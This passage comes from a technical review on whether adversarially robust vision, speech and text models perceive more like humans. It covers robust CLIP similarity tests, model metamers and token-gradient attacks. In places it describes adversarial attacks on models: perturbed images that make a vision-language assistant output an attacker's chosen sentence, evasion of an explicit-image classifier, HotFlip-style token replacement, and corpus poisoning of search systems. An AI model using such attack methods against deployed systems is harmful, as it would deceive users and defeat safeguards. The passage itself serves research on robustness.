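On BAPPS the robust encoders fell below 30%. BAPPS participants compare small distortions of one patch, so the vectors for the original and its two distorted versions probably lie close together, and a small perturbation can change which version is closer to the original. The correct answers come from people's judgments of the unperturbed images, so scoring this way assumes that people would give the same answers after the attack. That is reasonable when two NIGHTS images differ in pose or in the number of objects, but less certain for BAPPS, where the perturbation may be comparable to the distortions participants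 judged.

### Comparison with metrics built for the purpose

Other researchers have trained perceptual metrics directly on 2AFC data. DreamSim, by Fu and colleagues, joins the vectors of three encoders and fine-tunes the encoders on NIGHTS. In tests by Croce and colleagues, it scored 96.2% on NIGHTS, the highest of any model they tested, but 0.5% under adversarial attack. Before fine-tuning, the three encoders together scored 90.8%, while the single ConvNeXt-B encoder trained with TeCoA scored 92.3%.

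Ghazanfari and colleagues built two metrics meant to resist attacks. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS, an older metric that compares the features of a small image classifier, adversarially trained on BAPPS. LipSim uses a network whose output can never change by more than its input image does, which guarantees a minimum level of robustness. It learned first from DreamSim and then from NIGHTS. On NIGHTS, R-LPIPS scored 71.6% without an attack and 16.2% under attack, while the most robust version of LipSim scored 85.1% and 32.8%. Neither exceeded 7% under attack on BAPPS. The robust CLIP encoders did better than both under attack without any training on similarity judgements. However, they have no guarantee like LipSim's, and the evidence for their robustness is only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

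Fine-tuning on NIGHTS almost removed the advantage of robust encoders on that dataset. Croce and colleagues used unattacked images and LoRA, which learns a small correction to the encoder's weights. Standard ConvNeXt-B then reached 95.4%, compared with 95.3% with FARE and 95.0% with TeCoA. Standard CLIP must therefore already contain most of the information it needs to match people's judgments on NIGHTS, and fine-tuning on a modest number of human choices is enough to let it use that information. This is consistent with the invented example above, in which the relevant numbers were already present but an irrelevant one interfered with them.

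The robust encoders kept their advantage in some comparisons. On BAPPS, which this fine-tuning did not use, the standard encoder scored 71.2% and the robust ones 74.9% and 74.7%. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, the robust encoders also stayed ahead on NIGHTS, with 92.5% (FARE) and 94.5% (TeCoA) against 90.2% for the standard encoder. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the standard encoder still scored 0.0% under attack, while the FARE encoder's score under attack rose from 74.3% to 85.6%.

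### Other kinds of similarity

Two pictures can be alike because they look alike or because they show the same kind of thing. THINGS, a large collection of object images with human judgements, mainly tests the second kind of similarity. Its odd-one-out task uses objects from different categories, and random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Standard ConvNeXt-B matched 50.7% of those choices, compared with 51.2% for the FARE version and 48.1% for the TeCoA version. Robustness made little difference here and may have hurt slightly with TeCoA. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered scores on THINGS for most models, with DreamSim at 47.5%, so better agreement with people on visual resemblance does not bring better agreement on categories.

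The robust encoders also became less accurate at classifying images. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.8% to 62.6% with FARE and 67.1% with TeCoA. Across 13 other classification datasets, its average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2% with FARE and 56.2% with TeCoA. Their higher 2AFC scores therefore cannot come from a general improvement in visual ability. Similarly, among the standard encoders, ViT-L/14 classified ImageNet more accurately than ViT-B/32 but agreed less often with people on both 2AFC datasets, although the two differed in training data as well as size.

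These results are compatible with Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust classifiers categorise ambiguous images quite differently from people, because an encoder can rank two images by similarity as people do and still misclassify one of them. When Reznik and colleagues also accounted for participants' confidence and the strength of the models' predictions, they found only a weak positive correspondence, and only in the two convolutional networks among their four main classifiers.

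Image similarity is also used to find pictures of the same landmark. On a collection of photographs of Oxford, standard ConvNeXt-B scored 44.7 out of 100 for ranking quality, the FARE version 42.2 and the TeCoA version 34.1. On a similar collection from Paris, the scores were 74.6, 64.1 and 58.8. The standard encoder was therefore the best measure of similarity when "similar" meant showing the same building, whatever the viewpoint.

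Robustness helps more clearly when someone has a reason to alter images to avoid detection. Croce and colleagues classified images as safe or sexually explicit by finding the most similar image in a labelled set. The standard encoder recognised 91.6% of explicit images and the FARE encoder 92.2%. After an attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255 to try to make these images pass as safe, the standard encoder recognised 4.2% of them and the FARE encoder 75.0%.

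### Inverting a vector back into an image

2AFC scores come from ordinary images and mild distortions. Croce and colleagues used representation inversion, which Engstrom and colleagues had applied to classifiers, to see what else an encoder treats as similar. They started from a grey image with faint noise and changed its pixels over 500 steps to make its vector point in the same direction as a chosen photograph's.

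The search ended in noise with standard CLIP, but with the robust encoders it recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as lettering. A ConvNeXt-B vector has only 640 numbers, so it cannot determine every pixel. When Croce and colleagues repeated the search from different starting noise, the results differed mainly in small shifts and in whether the scene was mirrored. They conclude that the robust encoder captures what a picture means and ignores other aspects, as people do.

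Models, rather than human participants, rated the inversions of 100 MS-COCO photographs. Standard CLIP's noisy inversions had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals when measured with CLIP itself, but only 0.07 when measured with standard DINO. Inversions from the robust CLIP encoders FARE and TeCoA scored much higher with DINO, at 0.43 and 0.49 respectively. Agreement between encoders with different training is better evidence than an encoder's score for its own inversions, because a pattern that exploits one network may not affect another, but it still does not measure how many people would recognise the pictures.

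Croce and colleagues also searched for images that match a text, as the CLIPAG work did, but they used a single, undistorted view. Standard CLIP again produced mostly noise, while robust encoders produced recognisable features of famous people and paintings named in the prompts. When the search averaged over 32 distorted views, standard CLIP gave interpretable images too, and those from robust encoders had less fine-grained noise. This agrees with the CLIPDraw comparison on the effects of views and robustness, though the evidence here is selected pictures. Inverting text worked less well than inverting photographs. Croce and colleagues suspect that the cause is the "modality gap", in which CLIP's image and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of their shared space, so that no real image lies very close to a caption.

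### Robust encoders in vision-language assistants

LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about pictures by passing the output of a CLIP image encoder through a small connecting network into a language model. If robust encoders represent images more as people do, an assistant that uses one might make fewer mistakes about what is in a picture.

Schlarmann and colleagues tried this by replacing LLaVA's encoder with a robust one and changing nothing else. They measured hallucination, meaning reports of objects that are not in the picture, with POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is present. Answers are scored by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that the model finds. VQAv2 contains general questions about pictures, TextVQA has questions about writing in pictures, and ScienceQA has science questions with images.

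Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Double Visual Defense*, 2025) argued that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP less general. They trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the start, using more than five billion samples from the web, and then used it as the image encoder in a LLaVA model. In the table, higher scores are better, and the number after FARE or TeCoA is the limit on the size of adversarial perturbations during training, in units of 1/255.

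| Study | Image encoder | POPE | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | standard CLIP | 84.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 64.5 |
| | FARE, 2 | 80.8 | 71.7 | 31.9 | 63.4 |
| | FARE, 4 | 76.3 | 68.3 | 27.6 | 62.3 |
| | TeCoA, 4 | 72.2 | 63.2 | 20.7 | 59.9 |
| *Double Visual Defense* | standard CLIP | 85.9 | 76.6 | 46.1 | 69.6 |
| | ΔCLIP | 84.8 | 75.9 | 45.1 | 68.0 |
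| | FARE, 4 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 27.1 | 67.6 |
| | TeCoA, 4 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 20.4 | 65.3 |

On ordinary images, the assistant with the standard encoder did best on every measure in the table. Both papers report less hallucination, but only compared with earlier robust encoders. TeCoA often had the better 2AFC scores but has the worst scores in this table, so agreement about similarity is a poor guide to how well an encoder works in an assistant. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that LLaVA-1.5 did worse with a robust encoder. Accuracy on OK-VQA, another set of questions about pictures, fell from 56.3% with standard CLIP to 52.4% with FARE.

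Some of the performance drop in Schlarmann and colleagues' experiment may come from swapping the encoders. LLaVA's connecting network was trained on the standard encoder's vectors. FARE preserves those vectors only approximately, and its training loss covers just one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA uses the vectors of all the image's patches. LLaVA may therefore perform worse with the FARE encoder even if that encoder captures as much about the image as the standard one.

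ΔCLIP avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues trained the assistant with it, and the assistant's results came close to those with the standard encoder. But ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the standard encoder, and it was trained on different images, with partly synthetic captions and an additional captioning loss. These advantages could hide a loss of performance caused by robustness. An exact comparison would need a standard encoder of the same size trained on the same data. The results show that a robust encoder can nearly match a standard one on ordinary pictures, but they provide no evidence that robustness reduces hallucination. All of these tests used LLaVA-1.5 or similar open assistants from 2023, so the effect on current systems is unknown.

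Under attack, the order reverses and ΔCLIP does better than standard CLIP. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255, accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 0.3% with standard CLIP and to 59.6% with ΔCLIP. They then added a second defence by training the whole assistant on images perturbed to make it predict wrong words. This raised accuracy under attack to 64.9% but slightly lowered most scores on ordinary images.

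In these attacks, Wang and colleagues searched for perturbations that would make the doubly defended assistant write a sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as a warning that financial markets are crashing. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the pictures seemed to contain parts of that sentence as visible writing, although the search was not designed to draw letters. This resembles the readable gradients of robust classifiers. To make this assistant produce the words, the attack apparently had to add something to the picture that a person could also read. The evidence is a handful of sample images, and no participants tried to read them.

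## Hearing and speech networks tested with model metamers

Croce and colleagues used other networks to rate the images they recovered from robust CLIP encoders, so they did not measure how many of those images people would recognise. Recognition is easier to test with speech, because listeners' answers can be checked against the recorded word. Researchers can synthesise a sound that a speech network responds to as it does to a recorded word, play it to listeners and count how often they name the word. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, synthesised such stimuli, called model metamers, for vision and hearing networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, then tested whether adversarial training makes model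 metamers easier for people to recognise.

### Synthesising a metamer

For people, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look or sound identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen stage of a network, meaning a layer or block of layers. If *f*ₖ(*x*) stands for the activations at stage *k*, the metamers of a sound *x* form the set

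$$M_k(x)=\{x' : f_k(x')\approx f_k(x)\}$$

In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define the set this way for networks that process graphs and calculate its dimension near *x*. If the input consists of *d* numbers and tiny changes to it alter the activations in only *r* independent directions, there are *d* − *r* independent directions in which a tiny change has almost no effect on the activations.

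A two-second clip with 20,000 samples per second contains 40,000 numbers. If a network turns it into scores for 794 labels, *r* is at most 794, so at least 39,206 directions leave the scores almost unchanged. Every such network therefore has metamers. Many are harmless, because a speech recogniser should give a word the same label whichever speaker says it. The network differs from people only where a metamer no longer sounds like the word to them.

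Feather and colleagues made each metamer in five steps:

1. Play a recorded clip to the network and store its activations *A* at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new sound as very faint white noise, and compute its activations *A*′ at the same stage.
3. Compute the mismatch ‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖ and its gradient with respect to every sample of the new sound.
4. Change the sound in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone. Each change has a Euclidean length of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps.
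5. After 24,000 steps, check whether the match is good enough.

Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to match the original clip's more closely than the activations of randomly paired training clips matched each other, based on three similarity measures and a million random pairs. The network also had to give the metamer the same word label as the original clip.

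Generating model metamers is representation inversion applied at many stages of a network, with a success criterion. It uses nothing that favours natural results, such as the distorted views in the CLIP searches, because these aids can hide what a network is insensitive to. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty while making metamers for AlexNet, an early image classifier, people recognised more of them, but still fewer than the metamers made without the penalty from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

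In these networks, each stage receives only the output of the one before, so a metamer that matches the original at one stage also matches it at all later ones. Metamers from early stages usually resemble the original closely, but those from later stages can differ from it more and more, because later stages cannot recover information that earlier ones discard.

Feather and colleagues asked listeners to name the word they heard rather than judge whether two sounds were identical. Naming the word is the more lenient test, because a listener could tell two recordings apart by the speaker's voice, which a network trained only to name words has no reason to preserve. Anyone who cannot recognise the word in a metamer could also tell the metamer from the original recording.

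### From waveform to cochleagram

Both speech networks in the 2023 study begin with a cochleagram, a grid with frequency on one axis and time on the other. It resembles a spectrogram, but its frequency resolution and loudness scale approximate those of the human ear. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) describes how to compute one. A bank of 211 filters splits the sound into frequency bands between 50 hertz and 10 kilohertz, with finer resolution at low frequencies. The method then traces each band's envelope (how the strength of the sound rises and falls), keeps 200 values per second and raises each to the power 0.3. The result is a grid of 211 by 390 numbers.

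Raising each band's strength to the power of 0.3 gives small differences in quiet sounds more weight. If a band's strength rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, its value in the cochleagram rises by about 0.066. The same increase starting from 0.1 raises the value by only about 0.0015.

Training changes only the layers after the cochleagram stage. In CochResNet50, these layers form a ResNet-50, which processes the cochleagram as if it were an image. CochCNN9 uses a simpler convolutional network with nine stages. Every operation in the cochleagram stage is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to the waveform. Generating metamers and adversarial attacks requires these gradients.

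### What listeners heard

The networks learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 793 words. Listeners did the same task by typing a word, and the program accepted only words on the list. A random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. The test used 400 clips from recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text, each with a different word. Each listener heard a clip only once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one stage of one network.

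Feather and colleagues recruited listeners online and screened them for headphone use and attention. They ran six experiments with 120 listeners in total, 20 for each comparison of networks. People in an earlier laboratory version of the task recognised natural clips 86.3% of the time, and the online listeners did about as well.

For both standard networks, people were much worse at recognizing metamers from the late stages than from the early ones, though the networks still labelled the metamers correctly. Late-stage metamers sounded like noise to people, even though they produced almost the same activations in the network as clearly spoken words.

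The labels used in training do not seem to be the cause. Feather and colleagues also made metamers for four image networks that were trained, without labels, to produce similar activations for different crops of the same picture. People could hardly recognise the late-stage metamers of these networks either. Feather and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with speech, so it is unclear how speech encoders trained without labels would do.

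A network that fails the test cannot fully explain how people recognise words, but the brain may still use similar features. For example, people's hearing relies partly on statistics averaged over time, yet listeners could not recognise the speech when Feather and colleagues matched only such statistics.

### Adversarial training on sound

Feather and colleagues trained networks against adversarial perturbations of the waveform and of the cochleagram computed from it. Both kinds of training made the networks more robust.

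When training perturbed the waveform, listeners recognised the robust network's metamers better, on average across all stages, than the standard network's in four of five comparisons. The exception was a CochResNet50 trained with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1, whose metamers were no easier to recognise than the standard network's. With a limit of 0.5, the same architecture's metamers were easier to recognise.

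In both architectures, networks trained on perturbed cochleagrams produced metamers that were easier to recognise than those of the standard network and those of networks trained on perturbed waveforms. Partial eta squared, an effect size between 0 and 1, exceeded 0.84 in every comparison with the standard network. It was at least about 0.33 in the four successful waveform comparisons. Partial eta squared compares the average gain with how much the gain varied between listeners, so the high values for cochleagram training indicate a very consistent gain but don't measure how many more words people recognised.

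As a control, Feather and colleagues trained networks with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. Metamers from these networks were always harder to recognise than metamers from the adversarially trained networks, so in the speech networks the benefit came from searching for harmful perturbations. Croce and colleagues' tests of FARE had left this point open.

Listeners still could not recognise many of the late-stage metamers from networks that had undergone either kind of adversarial training, and every robust network's late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than natural speech.

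The reason perturbing the cochleagram works better than perturbing the waveform is not settled. One possible reason is the power of 0.3 applied to the cochleagram. A limit on changes to the waveform lets an attacker change the cochleagram a lot in quiet passages and very little in loud ones, while a limit on changes to the cochleagram applies equally to both, on a scale closer to the ear's. If so, the benefit depends on measuring the size of a perturbation in a way that suits human hearing. The training inputs need not be possible sounds, because a cochleagram has 82,290 numbers and the waveform only 40,000, so most small changes to a cochleagram produce one that no sound would give.

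In the same study, Feather and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise images generated from robust image classifiers, which Engstrom and colleagues had not done with their inversions. They made metamers for five such classifiers and had people sort them into 16 categories. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of the standard versions, and random perturbations again did not bring the same benefit. The late-stage images were still not fully recognisable, even though choosing among 16 categories is much easier than naming one of 793 words.

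### Recognisable metamers and measured robustness

If adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable by making networks robust, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 17 speech networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.63. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Feather and colleagues saw no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained networks. However, there were only a few of these, and the attacks used to measure robustness all changed the waveform, which may favour networks trained on perturbed waveforms over those trained on perturbed cochleagrams.

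In a larger comparison of 25 adversarially trained image classifiers, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Twenty-five networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

A comparison of two versions of AlexNet supports this conclusion. LowpassAlexNet smooths its internal signals before discarding some of their values, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. Both were more robust than the standard AlexNet, by about the same amount, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better, especially those from intermediate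 stages.

Robustness and recognisable metamers can come apart because they concern different sets of inputs. Let *I*(*x*) be the sounds that people cannot tell from *x*, *H*(*x*) the sounds in which they hear the same word, and *C*(*x*) the sounds that the network gives the same label. Robustness and success on the metamer test then amount to

$$I(x)\subseteq C(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_k(x)\subseteq H(x)$$

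Neither adversarial robustness nor success on the metamer test implies the other. For example, a network could label every clip of the word "water" correctly, however an attacker perturbs it, but also give some bursts of hiss the same activations as "water". It would be perfectly robust on that word and still fail the metamer test. Adversarial training directly enforces only robustness. Experiments have found that it also brings networks closer to passing the metamer test, but the definition of robustness does not guarantee this.

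(For sound, *I*(*x*) is a slightly idealised description of what an attacker may do. Dapello and colleagues note that listeners can often hear the perturbations that change a speech network's answer, even when these are small by the usual numerical measures.)

The recognisability of a network's metamers was also largely unrelated to how well the network predicted brain activity. Feather and colleagues used the speech networks to predict brain scans of eight people listening to 165 natural sounds. Across the whole auditory cortex, the correlation between prediction accuracy and metamer recognisability was −0.06. In the region that responds most to speech, it was 0.58, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A speech network can therefore meet one accepted standard of similarity to humans, predicting brain activity, even though most of its late-stage metamers sound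 like noise.

### Noise as another route to robustness

Dapello and colleagues made a speech network, CochResNet50, robust without training it on adversarial attacks. They added fresh random noise to the cochleagram every time the network processed a sound, inspired by biological neurons, whose responses to the same stimulus vary slightly. The training clips for all their speech networks already contained background sounds, so the standard network was also trained on noisy input.

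Robustness peaked when the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.125, about 90% of the average value in a cochleagram, and fell with more noise. At this level, accuracy under attacks that limited the change to each sample was only slightly below that of an adversarially trained CochResNet50. Adversarial training was better against attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. The network with added noise took about 18 hours to train, compared with about 114 for the adversarially trained one.

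Random noise can make a defence look better than it is, because it also disturbs the gradients that the attacker follows. Dapello and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over eight runs at every step of the attack. They also attacked the network with its noise switched off, and it was still more robust than the standard network, so training with noise must have changed the later layers.

The noise also protects the network directly while it is running. It gives each clip a range of possible cochleagrams, and a small perturbation shifts that range so little that it mostly overlaps the original. To measure this, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish noisy cochleagrams of clean clips from those of perturbed ones. The classifier failed more often when the attack was weaker. Too much noise is harmful, however, because the ranges for different words also begin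 to overlap.

Dapello and colleagues conclude that the noisy network learns "a more human-like representation", but they measured its accuracy under attack and the geometry of its activations, and did not test human listeners. The network does resemble people in one respect, since people also hear the right word despite such perturbations. Overlapping clouds of activations explain why small changes to a sound have little effect, but they do not show which large changes the network ignores, which is what metamers test.

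Feather and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that noise would make CochResNet50's metamers more recognisable. VOneAlexNet, which also relies on noise, had less recognisable metamers than an equally robust network without it, and training speech networks on random perturbations did not help as adversarial training did. Neither result settles the question, because VOneAlexNet is an image network and the random perturbations were only as large as the adversarial ones, whereas Dapello and colleagues' noise was nearly as strong as the signal. Settling it would require synthesising metamers from the noisy CochResNet50 and playing them to listeners.

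### Other networks as judges

Listening experiments are slow, so using networks in place of people would help. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks trained on the same kind of input. Across 144 stages of the speech networks, the share of metamers that listeners recognised correlated strongly with the average share that other networks labelled correctly.

People and other networks usually can't recognise a metamer from a late stage of a standard network, so much of what that network ignores must be peculiar to it. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks, and the effect was clearer when the training perturbed the cochleagram. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. If it had instead added new ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers better.

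People may have peculiarities of this kind too, in which case the networks would be more like us than they appear. Researchers can't check this by synthesising a metamer for an individual listener, because they would need access to all the relevant activity in that listener's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities in their networks, so a system can recognise words or objects without having so many of them.

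If the peculiarities belong to single networks, matching several networks at once should also remove them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with images in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted each image to match one network's activations for ten steps, then the next network's for ten steps, and continued in rotation for 40,000 steps. They assessed how natural the images looked using nine automatic measures, covering such things as noise and similarity to real photographs. Separately, they measured recognisability as the rate at which classifiers gave the metamer and the original the same label.

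Late-stage metamers from a single network were unrecognisable, as Feather and colleagues had found. But a group of four standard convolutional networks produced natural-looking, recognisable metamers without adversarial training. Metamers from a group of standard vision transformers (ViTs) were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. The paper gives conflicting accounts of robust transformers. Its introduction reports that their metamers looked natural but scored low on recognisability, while its results section counts them among the groups with recognisable metamers. If the introduction is right, natural appearance would be a poor substitute for a recognition test.

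As in Fort and Whitaker's work with CLIP, a suitable search produced recognisable content without robust training. But the classifier scores for these metamers are less reliable than those in Feather and colleagues' study. There, each metamer was generated from one network, and testing it on other networks helped show whether it depended on that network's peculiarities. An image optimised for several networks at once may still exploit weaknesses that most networks share, in which case other classifiers would classify it correctly even if people could not recognise it.

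## What a human-meaningful gradient could mean for text

A gradient with respect to pixels or sound has the same form as the input, so Tsipras and colleagues could display theirs as pictures. A text model splits its input into tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, called the token gradient, is also a list of numbers. Moving the embedding slightly along this gradient usually produces a vector that isn't the embedding of any token.

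*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) gives further reasons why the image definition does not carry over to text. A model first receives each token as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token's place in the vocabulary, and this code contains nothing about meaning. The paper also compares one token to one pixel, which is not enough to tell what a picture shows. The gradient at each token depends on the rest of the sentence, but it describes changes at that token's position only.

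### Estimating the effect of a replacement

A token gradient is easier to interpret as a prediction of what would happen if another token took this one's place. Let *L*(*e*) be the loss as a function of one token's embedding *e*, with the other tokens fixed, and let *g* be its gradient. For a replacement with embedding *e*′, Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(e')-L(e)=g\cdot(e'-e)+\tfrac12\,(e'-e)^{\top}H\,(e'-e)+\dots$$

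where *H* contains the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. Dropping everything after the first term leaves the first-order estimate *g*·(*e*′ − *e*).

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to find adversarial texts. They worked with the gradient with respect to the one-hot code *x*. If the columns of a matrix *E* are the embeddings, then *e* = *Ex*, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to *x* is *E*ᵀ*g*. Its entry for token *b* is *g*·*e*_b, so for replacing token *a* with token *b*,

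$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}=g\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

One forward and one backward pass therefore score every replacement at every position. For a 30-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,500, testing the replacements one at a time would take nearly a million runs of the model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), for example, still uses the method to choose token replacements that make a model's reasoning traces less useful for training another model.

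In an invented example with two-number embeddings, let "good" be at (1, 0) and let the gradient there be *g* = (1, 2).

| Replacement for "good" | Embedding *e*′ | *e*′ − *e* | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | (1.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| "awful" | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| a nonsense token | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 |

The estimate is zero for "awful", the replacement that matters most to a reader, and highest for the nonsense token. "Fine" and the nonsense token both lie in the direction of the gradient from "good", and the nonsense token scores ten times as much only because it is ten times as far away. The estimate is also least reliable at that distance, because the second-order term, which it leaves out, grows with the square of the distance. If curvature lowered the true change for "fine" by 0.04, to 0.46, the same curvature would lower it for the nonsense token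 by 4, to 1.

### How well the estimate predicts real changes

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024), a study of attacks on search systems, compared the gradient's estimated ranking of replacement tokens with the true ranking. The gradient ranked the best replacement first 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, ten tokens picked at random would include the best one about 0.03% of the time. The gradient is therefore good for drawing up a shortlist but poor at finding the single best replacement, so attack programs run the model on each shortlisted token to find its true effect. *GlitchMiner* (2024) limits its search to tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is most accurate.

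Interpretability researchers use the same linear estimate, called attribution patching, to predict how a language model's output would change if an activation took the value it has on another prompt. Its accuracy varies a lot. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that the estimates are generally good, except in the first layer and the early part of the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested one suspected cause of errors in the residual stream, a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and found that removing it from GPT-2 Small did not improve the estimates. A token's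 embedding enters the model at the start of the residual stream, so the effect of replacing a token is probably one of the harder ones to estimate.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) found much better agreement in a small Qwen model, where the median measured effect was within about 10% of the prediction. But that experiment only shrank a token's vector at one layer, rather than replacing it with another token's vector. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes large errors to the curvature that a linear estimate leaves out. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term for components whose estimates look unreliable.

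Because of these errors, a list of a token gradient's top replacements can contain sensible words and still misdescribe the model. Adversarial training might make the estimate more accurate by flattening the loss around each input. A robust model's gradient would then predict its behaviour better, even if the listed words looked no more sensible to people. The measurements above all come from standard models, so they don't test this.

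### Three places to perturb a text model

An attacker who can only submit text must change characters or tokens. The usual limit is a Levenshtein distance of *k*, meaning at most *k* insertions, deletions or replacements. Researchers who control the model can also add a small vector to its embeddings or to the activations of its inner layers. Training against these three kinds of change is called discrete, embedding-space and latent adversarial training, respectively.

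Embedding-space training is the closest to the image method, because embeddings can change by any small amount. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) starts from a version that takes one step along the gradient, so the perturbation is ε*g*/‖*g*‖. Miyato and colleagues introduced this method to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence. The perturbed embeddings usually correspond to no text, just as most perturbed cochleagrams correspond to no sound. Perturbed activations in the inner layers are even further from the input, and there may be no text that produces them.

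Robustness to changes in a model's embeddings does not guarantee robustness to changes in the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that read text character by character, and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training on perturbed embeddings lowered this to 87.4%, while training on real character replacements lowered it to 69.3%. Hou and colleagues found a similar gap in *TextGrad* (2022) with BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Across five tests with adversarial texts, the standard model averaged 15.5% accuracy, and four versions trained on perturbed embeddings averaged between 15.1% and 19.7%. A version trained on texts altered by the TextGrad attack averaged 41.3%, though its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.1% to 80.4%. One of the five tests used the TextGrad attack itself, which favours this version, but it also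 did much better than the others against an attack that was not used in its training.

A small change to the text can also cause a large change in the model's representation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the new word's representation were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the nearest five.

Discrete adversarial training gives a weaker reason to expect readable gradients than pixel training does. In images, adversarial training covers a whole neighbourhood of each input. If the loss hardly changes anywhere in that neighbourhood, the gradient there must be small in every direction. Discrete training controls the loss only at separate points, the embeddings of the altered texts. A function's values at separate points don't limit its slope there, so a model could in principle withstand every allowed replacement and still have an arbitrary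 token gradient. Real networks are smooth enough, though, that their robustness to replacements and their token gradients are probably related.

### Changes that people would not notice

If an image changes by at most 4/255 per pixel, people do not see the change and the picture still shows the same thing. In text, an edit can meet one of these requirements without the other. A typo is easy to see but rarely changes the meaning. Replacing a word can reverse the meaning even when the new sentence looks natural. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", where a classifier should change its answer.

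Changing characters is the safer choice. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers classify 600 news texts, half of which contained altered characters that fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. People could therefore still understand the altered texts, but they must often have noticed the misspellings.

Changing one character can turn a word into another, such as "cat" into "car". *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore forbids attacks that create new English words. Adversarially training CLIP's text encoder without this rule lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with the rule lowered it less. Presumably the unrestricted training made the encoder give captions about different things nearly the same vector.

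Changes to whole words need stricter rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left very common words such as "the" alone. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. More permissive attacks succeed far more often but do not reliably keep the meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue for avoiding word replacement, citing a report by TextGrad's developers that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. TextGrad already penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability, so fluent wording evidently does not guarantee unchanged meaning.

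People often notice such changes too. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 participants more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine word-based attacks. Participants identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer, and picked out the exact altered word 52.38% of the time.

This problem affects training as well as measurement. A model trained to give the same answer before and after a change of meaning learns to ignore a difference that people care about. It would score higher on the usual robustness measures but become less human-aligned.

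### Robustness on and off the data manifold

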